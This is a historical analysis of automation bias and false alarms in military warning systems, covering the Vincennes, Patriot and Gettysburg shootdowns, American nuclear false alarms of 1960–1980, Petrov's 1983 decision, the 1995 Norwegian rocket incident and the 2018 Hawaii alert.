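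The crew was also changing shifts, and the new operators did not know that the IFF system had failed, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly.

A missing IFF reply is evidence that an aircraft is an enemy only if the IFF system works. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft and from no enemy ones. A missing reply is then 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If the system is broken, a missing reply is equally likely from both, so it doesn't help the crew tell them apart. Nobody had told the new operators about the fault, so they could have reasoned correctly from the screen and still been badly wrong.

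Navy training had long encouraged crews to treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. A 1991 manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned that IFF equipment could malfunction, but told crews to assume that a contact was hostile if time was short and no correct reply came. That rule is much more dangerous when the equipment fails, because crews may then assume that a friendly aircraft is hostile.

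The Navy's investigators found that the crew of USS Gettysburg had relied too heavily on the ship's technology, but they placed most of the blame on the captain's decision to fire, according to Breaking Defense (2025). They concluded that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The ship had returned to the carrier only three days before the shootdown, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports, leaving the two crews little chance to train together again. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

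### Which cases show automation bias?

| Case | Wrong or misleading machine output | Contrary evidence available | Other major causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | IFF code from another aircraft | Climb shown on consoles | "Assumed enemy" rule, no altitude on large screens, gun battle |
| Tornado | Missile symbol | Little within the time available | Broad criteria, no IFF reply, missing communications |
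| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile track | Unclear | Automatic mode |
| Gettysburg | Friendly jets shown as unknown | Several signs that they were friendly | IFF fault, shift change, poor preparation |

The Tornado shootdown most resembles automation bias, because the Patriot crew followed a wrong machine output. However, the crew had little other evidence to check it against, and the Army had trained crews to trust a system with very broad criteria for classifying targets. That decision explains the shootdown better than a mental shortcut by the operators does. In the F/A-18 case, if Scharre's account is right, nobody approved the launch, and the main failure was confusion about what the system would do in automatic mode.

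Vincennes only partly fits its frequent description as the opposite case, in which people rejected a machine that was right. The officer advising Rogers relied on his colleague's report and never looked at the altitude on his own console. He behaved much like an operator with automation bias, except that he trusted another person instead of a machine. The sailor who announced the F-14 did trust a machine reading, but the indicator's poor design made it easy to connect the reading with the wrong aircraft.

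The Gettysburg shootdown is the strongest candidate for automation bias, because the crew apparently had several other signs that the jets were friendly. But the screen marked the jets as unknown, and people then treated them as hostile. The crew might have trusted the screen much less if they had known about the IFF fault.

### Blaming the operators

Critics of the term object that "automation bias" can become a new name for human error. Investigators know the outcome, so the evidence that the crew missed looks more obvious to them than it did at the time. The label then draws attention to the last person who could have prevented the shootdown, and away from the people who designed the display, wrote the rules or approved the training. In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings on Vincennes blamed the sailors and not Aegis. Yet Crowe and Crist evidently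 thought the problems went beyond the sailors, since Crowe recommended changes to the displays and Crist ordered a correction to the rule that labelled every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy.

The objection is strongest for Patriot, whose crews did roughly what the Army had taught them. It is weaker for Gettysburg, where the investigators criticised the equipment and preparation but still thought the captain should not have fired. Kahn and colleagues count an organisation's rules as a source of automation bias, which partly avoids the problem but stretches the term to cover almost any policy that leads people to rely on a machine.

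Refusing to blame anyone can also hide failures. Crist issued an administrative censure over Vincennes, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice, according to the Department of Defense report. Crowe argued that the errors did not amount to culpable conduct. In both decisions the military was judging its own people, and it had reasons to protect its officers as well as its expensive new combat system.

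One way to judge whether a crew's personal failings mattered is to ask whether another trained crew would have done better with the same displays, orders and time. If most crews would have fired, the remedy lies mainly in the system they were using. None of these inquiries compared enough crews to answer that question, and the comparison with Sides is only a rough substitute.

Inquiries tend to follow disasters, so they provide little evidence of how often trust in automation saved lives. The habit of accepting Patriot's classifications led to the deaths of three allied airmen, but it also helped crews shoot down real missiles in time. Less trust might have saved the aircraft but also let some of those missiles through.

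## American nuclear false alarms, 1960 to 1980

Several times between 1960 and 1980, American missile warning officers saw a Soviet attack on their screens that was not happening. Like the air-defence crews, they had received badly wrong data from their machines, but unlike those crews, they could usually check it against direct readings from satellites and radars, and they had a few minutes to do so. Declassified papers show how they made these checks and why some officials feared the checks might fail next time.

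### The moon and a test tape

On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack to NORAD. The radar was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which had entered service that year. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the reported certainty of the attack at 99.9%. The radar had in fact detected the moon rising over Norway. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the report put NORAD on its highest level of alert. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive, which cites *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a formerly top-secret history by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

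A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. An echo from a missile 5,000 kilometres away arrives after about a thirtieth of a second, but an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar may have sent many more pulses. If it matches the late echo to a recent pulse, the moon appears to be an object only a few thousand kilometres away.

The 99.9% figure probably described how well the echoes matched those of missiles, not the chance of an attack. NORAD did not yet have a working infrared satellite system to check the radar against, so officers had to find other reasons for doubt.

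More false warnings, some involving NORAD, came during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and remained almost unknown for decades. The political scientist Scott Sagan described several in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came into view, and they confused the two.

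Official counts of these events are low. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976, and that NORAD had reported no confidence in any of them. Three months later, Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, recorded the third threat assessment conference of that year. A computer error at the PARCS radar had caused it, and NORAD found the error within seven minutes. Odom thought an attack very unlikely from the start, because PARCS would be one of the last sensors to detect incoming missiles and the earlier ones had reported nothing. Three conferences in half a year suggest a much higher rate than Brzezinski's, so his count may have covered only the more serious alarms.

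### A simulated attack on live screens

By 1979, NORAD was using a new computer system called 427M while still developing it, and it ran some tests on the same machines that handled real warnings. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. On 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) sent Brzezinski the explanation of the false alarm that Harold Brown had written for Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack on their screens was false. Their display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, and a later National Security Archive collection puts the total number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon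 and the alternate centre in Maryland. All four command posts were displaying the same test data.

Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that their direct sensor data contradicted the alarm, and NORAD's staff began to notice after about a minute. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference decided in less than six minutes that the attack was not real, so nobody convened the higher conference that would have included the President.

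NORAD still launched ten interceptors, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the President or the Secretary of Defense.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment. The eight-minute figure may refer to a later step than the one Brown timed. If a submarine missile took 15 minutes to arrive, an eight-minute assessment would use up more than half the warning time.

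Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews increased their readiness. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered any nuclear force to a higher alert. Brown's account is the better evidence because he was writing secretly to the President within two weeks of the event and admitted other mistakes. But official accounts of the incident were not always accurate. According to Sagan, the State Department wrongly told America's NATO allies that an earlier alert had caused the interceptors to take off.

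Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls that account a distortion, because the simulation was already running as a test and somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. In March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Brown nevertheless told Carter that NORAD had made a recurrence impossible by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without advance coordination and warning. Less than four months later, NORAD received test data as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of Pentagon memoranda, describes both cases. On 5 March, a computer at a new Pave Paws radar treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, during a test of the 427M system, a satellite ground station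 in Australia sent out test data as real because a switch was in the wrong position.

A general was monitoring each test, and everyone taking part in the second had 72 hours' notice. Officers recognised both errors immediately, and no forces reacted. The precautions did not keep test data out of the live system, but they gave officers good reason to think any missiles on the screen were false. The same expectation could be dangerous if a real attack began during a test.

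### The 3 a.m. telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

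When the National Security Archive published the papers in 2012, it dated this call to 9 November 1979. Gates's explanation, a military exercise tape, fits that date, but Sagan puts the November alarm in the morning, which doesn't match the hour of the call. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980. That alarm began before 3 a.m., and its missile counts included 200 and 2,020, but no exercise tape was involved.

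Odom's own notes add to the doubt. The Pentagon did telephone him at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, when a radar falsely reported a single submarine-launched missile off Oregon. In a note that day, he told Brzezinski that the White House "could have put you and the President on the line instantly", so it evidently had not. The National Security Archive also quotes him on the conference of 3 June 1980: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". This is evidence that Odom was on the line at the right hour, but not that Brzezinski was.

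Brzezinski may have combined several alarms into one memory. Odom could also have left a call out of a note because its recipient already knew about it. The story is still second-hand and too uncertain to show how close any of these alarms came to reaching Carter.

### Random 2s in May and June 1980

The next false attack warnings came from a fault in NORAD's communications equipment. On 28 May 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, staff at the alternate centre in Maryland briefly saw 9,000. Nobody took alert action, but NORAD began to investigate.

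The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The timeline below combines Brown's Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June with Hart and Goldwater's account, with times measured from the first false display.

| Time | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Strategic Air Command sees 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | It calls NORAD, which sees none |
| Under 2 minutes | | Bomber crews go to their aircraft and start engines |
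| Soon afterwards | Strategic Air Command's display clears | Crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 minutes | Strategic Air Command sees 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon sees 200 submarine missiles | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
| Soon afterwards | The display shows 220 ICBMs that have all already landed | The Pentagon convenes a threat assessment conference, and Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
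| 32 minutes | | The conference ends |
| 33 minutes | | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and command posts were seeing different numbers. A report that 220 missiles had already landed was also easy to disbelieve because nobody had reported an explosion.

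After this alarm, NORAD added software to recognise the error and stop the false data, but it failed. On the afternoon of 6 June, displays showed 2,000 ICBMs at Strategic Air Command, 6 missiles at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the alternate centre. Some bomber crews started their engines again. The Pentagon convened a missile display conference after two minutes, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. The alert ended after 17 minutes. The GAO later listed a threat assessment conference for that day, but Odom's note from the White House that afternoon contradicts this.

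### Why NORAD could not see the false missiles

NORAD's main computers analysed sensor data and passed the results to a smaller computer called a multiplexer, which put them into messages for the other command posts. NORAD's own screens bypassed the multiplexer, so they stayed correct when it failed.

The multiplexer also sent messages when there was nothing to report, so that the other posts could tell that their lines were working. These filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, including spaces for the number of submarine missiles and ICBMs, which normally contained zeros. When an integrated circuit failed, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and both the digits it changed and the command posts that received them were random.

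The filler messages were useful because they tested the same lines and format that a real warning would use, but this also meant that a single wrong digit could turn a routine line check into a report of an attack. The press concentrated on the price of the circuit, 46 cents, while the GAO blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. The GAO's explanation is more useful because any electronic part may eventually fail, and a better message format would have made the failure look like a fault on the line.

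The errors were easy to recognise because they were random. If the circuit had sent every command post the same plausible number, officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt. The false attack in November 1979 was consistent and realistic, so checking it against the sensors mattered even more.

Stray 2s explain most of the numbers on the screens, but they do not obviously explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the 6 at the Pentagon on 6 June. Neither Brown nor the senators discussed these. Engineers suspected tarnish on the circuit's pins, but four separate analyses ruled that out. In one of the four, the manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, and NORAD's own engineers concluded that the circuit itself was to blame. But in July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get it to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The circuit was probably the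 cause, but nobody had proved it.

### Where Brown and the senators differ

Brown wrote his memorandum one day after the last alarm, while Hart and Goldwater reported four months later, after briefings and interviews. The two accounts agree on the main events of 3 June, but Brown did not mention that Strategic Air Command called NORAD early on, or that Strategic Air Command's display cleared and the crews shut down their engines before the false missiles reappeared. By the senators' account, officers had begun to relax their response within minutes, and new false data then prolonged the incident.

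Brown also gives a different reason for the threat assessment conference than Hart and Goldwater do. In Brown's account, the Pentagon escalated to this conference and asked NORAD for an assessment after 220 ICBMs appeared on its screen. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer convened it "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everyone knew there was no threat.

The senators' explanation is hard to accept in full, because a threat assessment conference also starts preparations for war. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of that response, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours. The duty officer may have believed that the alarm was false and still wanted senior people to confirm it. If so, he could not get that confirmation under the procedures without setting off further military action.

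The accounts of 6 June differ more seriously. Brown described that alarm as a recurrence that the new software had failed to prevent. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. The GAO also wrote that the false data appeared "during operational testing".

Both versions can be true. NORAD may have restarted the suspect equipment on purpose and expected the new software to catch any false data, but Carter could easily have concluded from Brown's memorandum that the fault had come back by itself. If the senators were right, NORAD was looking for the fault on lines that still led to the bomber force. Much the same practice had allowed simulated data onto the live screens in November.

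Bomber crews started their engines during an attempt to reproduce a known error. The rules at the time required Strategic Air Command's duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of a missile attack, so he could have been right to alert them even if he was almost certain that the indication was false.

### Worries about complacency

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested to Carter about the November alarm in a message that Vance (1979), the Secretary of State, passed on. Brezhnev called the error "fraught with a tremendous danger" and was also alarmed by reports that nobody had told Carter or his Secretary of Defense about it at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the protest as the start of a propaganda campaign. In its reply, the United States called the protest "inaccurate and unacceptable".

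Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the United States could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying. He wrote to Vance that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the "complacency about handling them" disturbing. His remark is better evidence about officials in Washington, who may have been too ready to treat each alarm as proof that the safeguards worked, than about warning officers, although it is sometimes taken to show that those officers had become careless. Shulman was a diplomat objecting to the tone of a letter, and he was poorly placed to judge how closely duty officers watched their screens.

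After the November incident, Brown told Carter that it offered "considerable reassurance". By June he was less comfortable. In a memorandum, he called the situation "very serious", wrote that his confidence in the computers had weakened further, and resolved that repeated false alarms must not cause a real one to be ignored. He wanted to strengthen the human safeguards immediately, before engineers had repaired the machines. This made the country more dependent on officers' judgement when they had most reason to distrust their displays.

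Hart and Goldwater were more worried about confusion than about fatigue. They noticed "an air of confusion" among the command posts on 3 June after officers had decided that the data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. Officers still searching for the source of the error might have mistaken the first real missiles for more false data. The senators also doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every such case, and asked whether training gave officers the right balance between following checklists and using their own judgement.

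The alarms of June 1980 provide only limited evidence about whether false alarms caused fatigue. Officers ended Strategic Air Command's alert after 17 minutes on 6 June, compared with 33 minutes three days earlier. They still compared the display with the sensors, so the faster response looks more like learning than fatigue. The bombers' response does not show whether the duty officer was taking the alarms less seriously, because his orders did not depend on what he believed. The White House received calls about such events only two or three times a year, and Odom still found them frightening. The officers who assessed several events a day left no comparable notes.

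### What the military changed

After the alarm of 6 June, NORAD switched from the suspect equipment to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This removed the risk that the same fault would recur, but NORAD lost some of the displays it used to analyse an attack in detail. The command posts also kept a voice line open continuously, so that an officer who saw missiles on screen could immediately ask the other posts what they were seeing.

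Engineers then removed the spaces for numbers of missiles from the filler messages, which now reported only the state of the communications system. NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, with an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out. Its commander in chief now had to release every outgoing warning. This gave NORAD a chance to stop false data but added a step during a real attack.

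New software traced each message through its preparation to check that nothing had altered it. NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a short code from the message and attaches it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and a different result means the message changed in transit. This check can catch a stray 2 if the fault occurs after the sender has calculated the code. It would not have caught the false alarm of November 1979, because the simulated attack data were false before NORAD sent them.

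The Air Force built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, at a cost of $16 million, to keep simulated data away from the live system. It began limited operation in September 1980. According to Hart and Goldwater, approvals that would normally have taken 12 to 18 months took less than two. The GAO expected the centre to prevent another alarm like the one in November, since NORAD would no longer test software on the computers that gave real warnings.

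Strategic Air Command also began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. This comparison would probably have prevented both engine starts in June, but it would also use up some of the few minutes that crews would need to escape a real attack. The senators called the change interim.

In July 1980, Brown warned Carter that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert. The GAO (1985) told Congress that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that NORAD's command centre was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply. Bruce Blair wrote that the system continued to fail after 1980, although those failures did not lead to alerts.

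## Soviet and Russian false alarms, and alarms since the Cold War

Soviet warning officers also had to decide whether the attacks on their screens were real, but there is much less evidence of how they decided. No Soviet counterpart to Harold Brown's memoranda is public. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls the documentary evidence "virtually nonexistent" and relies mostly on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. Some of the best-known stories therefore rest on what participants said years later. Others are doubtful because better evidence contradicts them, and only a few are documented in official records or reports published at the time.

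### Five missiles on 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south-west of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. A wall panel lit up with the word "launch", and the computer reported with "high reliability" that the United States had fired a missile. It soon reported four more, and the panel changed to "missile attack". *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) draws on *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov.

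The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), had been in service for less than a year. Soviet radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, 12 of the satellites had already failed.

Petrov was a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He also worked regular 12-hour shifts at the centre, and that night he was standing in for a sick colleague. His duty was to check any warning and report his assessment to the headquarters of the early-warning army, and he did not control any missiles.

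The crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault. They could also check the satellite's pictures. Podvig writes that this check did not confirm a launch, whereas Chatham House writes that poor weather made visual confirmation impossible. The difference matters because a picture with no missile in it is evidence against an attack only if the view was clear. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

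### Why Petrov doubted the computer

Petrov's later explanations match the terms of Bayes' rule quite well. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, so he started from a low base rate. His training taught him to expect hundreds of missiles, so a real attack would probably not have looked like what the system reported. He also knew the system was immature and that false alarms happened.

The small number of missiles alone could have been strong evidence against an attack. If only 1 in 100 attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing five would divide the odds of an attack by 50.

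Petrov's base rate for an attack is easier to dispute. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence had been searching for signs of an American first strike. Another officer could reasonably have thought an attack more likely that night than Petrov did.

Chatham House reports that Petrov became more suspicious when the console showed the highest reliability rating, because he did not think the system could technically achieve it. An officer who knew less about the software might have taken the rating as a reason to believe the alarm.

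Many accounts add that the ground radars had detected nothing. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars would not have detected missiles until minutes after the satellites did. If a missile took 30 minutes to arrive and the radars could detect it only in the last 15, they would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack too. The lack of radar detections was therefore weak evidence of a false alarm at first and became strong evidence only later.

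Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, according to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022). Even at those odds, calling it false was a sensible decision. If he was wrong, radar would have detected the missiles within minutes, whereas confirming a false alarm could have pushed his superiors towards preparing a nuclear strike.

His argument about numbers would also have led him to dismiss a few real missiles, whether aimed at command posts or fired by accident, because they would have looked much the same on his screen.

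### The sunlight explanation

A Soviet commission found that the software had wrongly processed the signal in difficult lighting conditions. This finding is known from the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, a retired general, rather than from the official document itself.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out how sunlight could have caused the error. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of the bright Earth. Their sensors probably recorded infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. Sunlight reflected from the ground would normally fade on its long path through the atmosphere, but sunlight reflected from high clouds would pass through much less air.

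Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana when the alarm sounded. High clouds above the base could have reflected far more sunlight than usual into the sensor. More "launches" would have appeared as other clouds reflected the light. In that case, the five detections shared a cause, and the later ones added little evidence of an attack.

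The physicists call their explanation a guess, but the next Soviet step supports it. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, over the eastern Atlantic, to view the same fields from a different angle. The Chatham House account reports that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and found that their readings matched, which is harder to explain. Satellites at other angles should not have seen the same reflection, so either they shared a software error or the report is wrong on this detail.

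### What the officers above Petrov could have done

In Podvig's account, the computer apparently sent the alarm up the chain to the General Staff automatically, and Petrov's assessment followed. Officers at headquarters seem to have been telephoning him for more information. This casts doubt on the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning from his superiors, and on his later statement, repeated by Kimball, that he broke protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow.

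Petrov could not have launched anything either. The command post of the early-warning army, the air defence headquarters and the General Staff stood between him and the political leadership. If the General Staff judged an alarm valid, it would set up a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could then issue a "preliminary command".

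In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the channels that would transmit one, but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to launch.

The Soviet Union considered launching on warning in the late 1960s but chose to ride out an attack and then retaliate. In the early 1980s it began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way. This procedure still depended on detecting the first explosions, so it was slower than the American option of launch under attack. Podvig concludes that the worst likely result of a mistake in 1983 was a preliminary command, and he told Korducki that nobody would have pressed the button.

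Bruce Blair disagreed, arguing that Soviet leaders, told of an attack and given only a couple of minutes, would have chosen to retaliate. Podvig's account of the procedure is more convincing because it describes each step and explains why Soviet planners wanted the procedure. But it depends on a few former insiders, and frightened leaders do not always follow procedures. Nobody can know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, although officers above him had their own chances to find the error.

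His decision was still impressive. He contradicted a computer whose designers were proud that it did not need human judgement, and he did not know what his superiors would do. By his own account, the investigators then tried to blame him. He told a Moscow newspaper in 2004 that if he had received a medal, someone would have had to take the blame for the system.

### Officers who expected errors

The Soviet Union, like NORAD, had a false alarm caused by training data. On 13 January 1978, a senior Communist Party official visited a warning radar in the Far East, and its commander demonstrated the system by running the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China to every higher command post, including the General Staff. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March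 1979, a computer treated an American missile trajectory used for calibration as real. Podvig cites a Russian history of the system for both accounts.

In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent the Soviet missile forces a false order to go on combat alert. The order reached about 30 command centres, and only one obeyed it. According to Podvig, the others recognised it as a mistake. He counts the officers' low opinion of their equipment among the reasons that false alarms did so little harm.

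The officers' discounting of the order looks like the cry-wolf effect working as a safeguard. The accounts do not establish whether they had checked the order and had good reasons to discount it, or whether malfunctions had taught them to ignore such orders, in which case they might have ignored a real one too. The Soviet Union could tolerate more doubt than a country that planned to fire before the warheads landed, because Soviet plans for retaliation did not depend on a fast response to the first alarm.

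### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A Russian warning radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it. The launch and detection are well documented, but much of what supposedly happened in Moscow afterwards is not.

Norway's foreign ministry had written to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994, naming the rocket and giving a launch period from 15 January to 10 February. According to *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, a newspaper report by Higgins published the week after the launch, the ministry also notified airmen and, on launch day, broadcast the details to shipping. A Russian government spokesman confirmed that Moscow had received full information. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the notice never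 reached the radar operators and perhaps not their command centre either.

Even operators who had read the December letter would have known only that a rocket might fly on any of 27 mornings. They might also have expected a smaller rocket, because the Black Brant XII was much larger than the more than 600 rockets Andøya had launched before.

The rocket also looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues compared the two flight paths. The Black Brant's first two stages fell away below the radar's view. Its spent third stage then coasted into view behind the fourth, trailing it by about the same distance as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. The two rockets also shed their nose cones at similar heights and speeds.

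The Black Brant crossed the path that American ICBMs would take to Moscow, although it was flying away from Russia. A Trident there could have set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. A single missile seems an even less likely way to start a war than the five in Petrov's alarm, but his argument that a real attack would involve many missiles is weaker when one missile could be the first step. Russian satellites could provide evidence of whether a larger attack was under way, because they were watching the American missile fields and would have seen a mass launch. However, they could not watch for Tridents launched from the Atlantic or the Pacific.

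### Did the alert reach Yeltsin?

That afternoon, the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Russian forces had shot down a combat missile. It withdrew the story within about an hour and blamed a senior military source, according to The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm*. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin told Interfax that he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time and that he and his generals had followed the rocket "from beginning to end".

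Reporters immediately doubted Yeltsin's account. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* reported that it was unclear whether this suitcase was the one that controls nuclear weapons, and that diplomats suspected a political motive. The Russian army was doing badly in Chechnya, and Yeltsin used the interview to praise its competence. He also called the rocket small, although it weighed about six tons.

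Forden, Podvig and Postol wrote in 2000 that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm. Postol (2015) still treated it as known that the military had called Yeltsin and kept him informed. By 2025, Podvig no longer believed that Yeltsin had used the suitcase during the flight. No disinterested source who knew the system had confirmed it, and some evidence suggested that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin a day later. The main evidence for the story is Yeltsin's own statement, and he had a reason to exaggerate.

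Specialists also disagree about the danger. In a 1998 *Washington Post* passage collected by Russia Matters, Hoffman wrote that these "may have been some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age". He reported a heightened alert throughout Russia's strategic forces. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, said it was not a full strategic alert, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, makes the strongest claim, writing that Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack".

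No account cited by Podvig reports even a preliminary command, so EUCOM's claim has little support. Postol makes a better argument for concern, and Podvig's doubts about the suitcase do not affect it. Relations between Russia and the West were good in 1995, which made an attack seem unlikely, and Postol thinks the same radar track would have been much more dangerous during a crisis.

### The Hawaii alert of January 2018

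At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios in Hawaii carried a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message told people to take shelter and added, "This is not a drill." There was no missile, and a correction followed 38 minutes later. The Federal Communications Commission and the state government both investigated, so this false alarm is much better documented than the Soviet ones.

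The commission found that a night-shift supervisor at the state's emergency agency had decided to test the incoming day shift without notice. Posing as the US Pacific Command, the supervisor played a recording over the telephone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill", which belonged in the script for a real attack. The day-shift supervisor had misunderstood when the test would take place and was not overseeing the officers who received the call.

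Most of the officers understood that it was a test. The officer at the alert terminal chose the live alert, and later wrote that the attack had seemed real. The software's confirmation prompt had the same wording for live alerts and tests, and no second person had to approve the choice. The state inquiry found that this officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The commission's investigators could not interview the officer, so the account of what the officer believed still rests on the officer's own statement.

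In 2017, North Korea had tested missiles capable of reaching the United States. Hawaii had also recently resumed testing its attack sirens, so an alert seemed more plausible than it would have a few years earlier.

The agency learned from Pacific Command within about three minutes that there had been no launch. It soon cancelled the alert, but this only stopped the system from sending it to more phones. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. It had no correction message ready for phones, so staff had to write one and check with federal officials how to send it, and the official correction reached phones at 8:45. Three days later, the Japanese broadcaster NHK sent a false report of a North Korean missile, but corrected it in about five minutes.

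No missile warning sensor failed in Hawaii, and the military knew there was no attack. The case is therefore evidence about public alerts rather than about how often strategic warning systems fail.

### Since 2000, and what secrecy hides

One other public alarm did begin with a real launch. On 12 December 2020, Ramstein Air Base, an American base in Germany, told people to take cover from a missile attack. The base later explained that its command post had been notified of a real missile launch, which officers then recognised as part of an exercise. Its statement describes the case only in outline. No counts of American conferences like those of 1979 and 1980 are public for the years since 2000, so nobody outside the government can calculate a recent rate of false alarms.

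| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training data caused a Soviet alarm in 1978, and a missile trajectory used for calibration was treated as real in 1979 | Testimony, from a later Russian history |
| Petrov judged the 1983 alarm false | Testimony, from Petrov and a retired general |
| Clouds over Montana caused the 1983 alarm | Testimony that lighting was to blame; the clouds are an inference |
| Petrov alone prevented a launch in 1983 | Doubtful |
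| A Russian radar detected the Norwegian rocket in 1995 | Documented |
| Yeltsin used the nuclear suitcase during the rocket's flight | Doubtful |
| A drill led to the Hawaii alert in 2018 | Documented by two inquiries |

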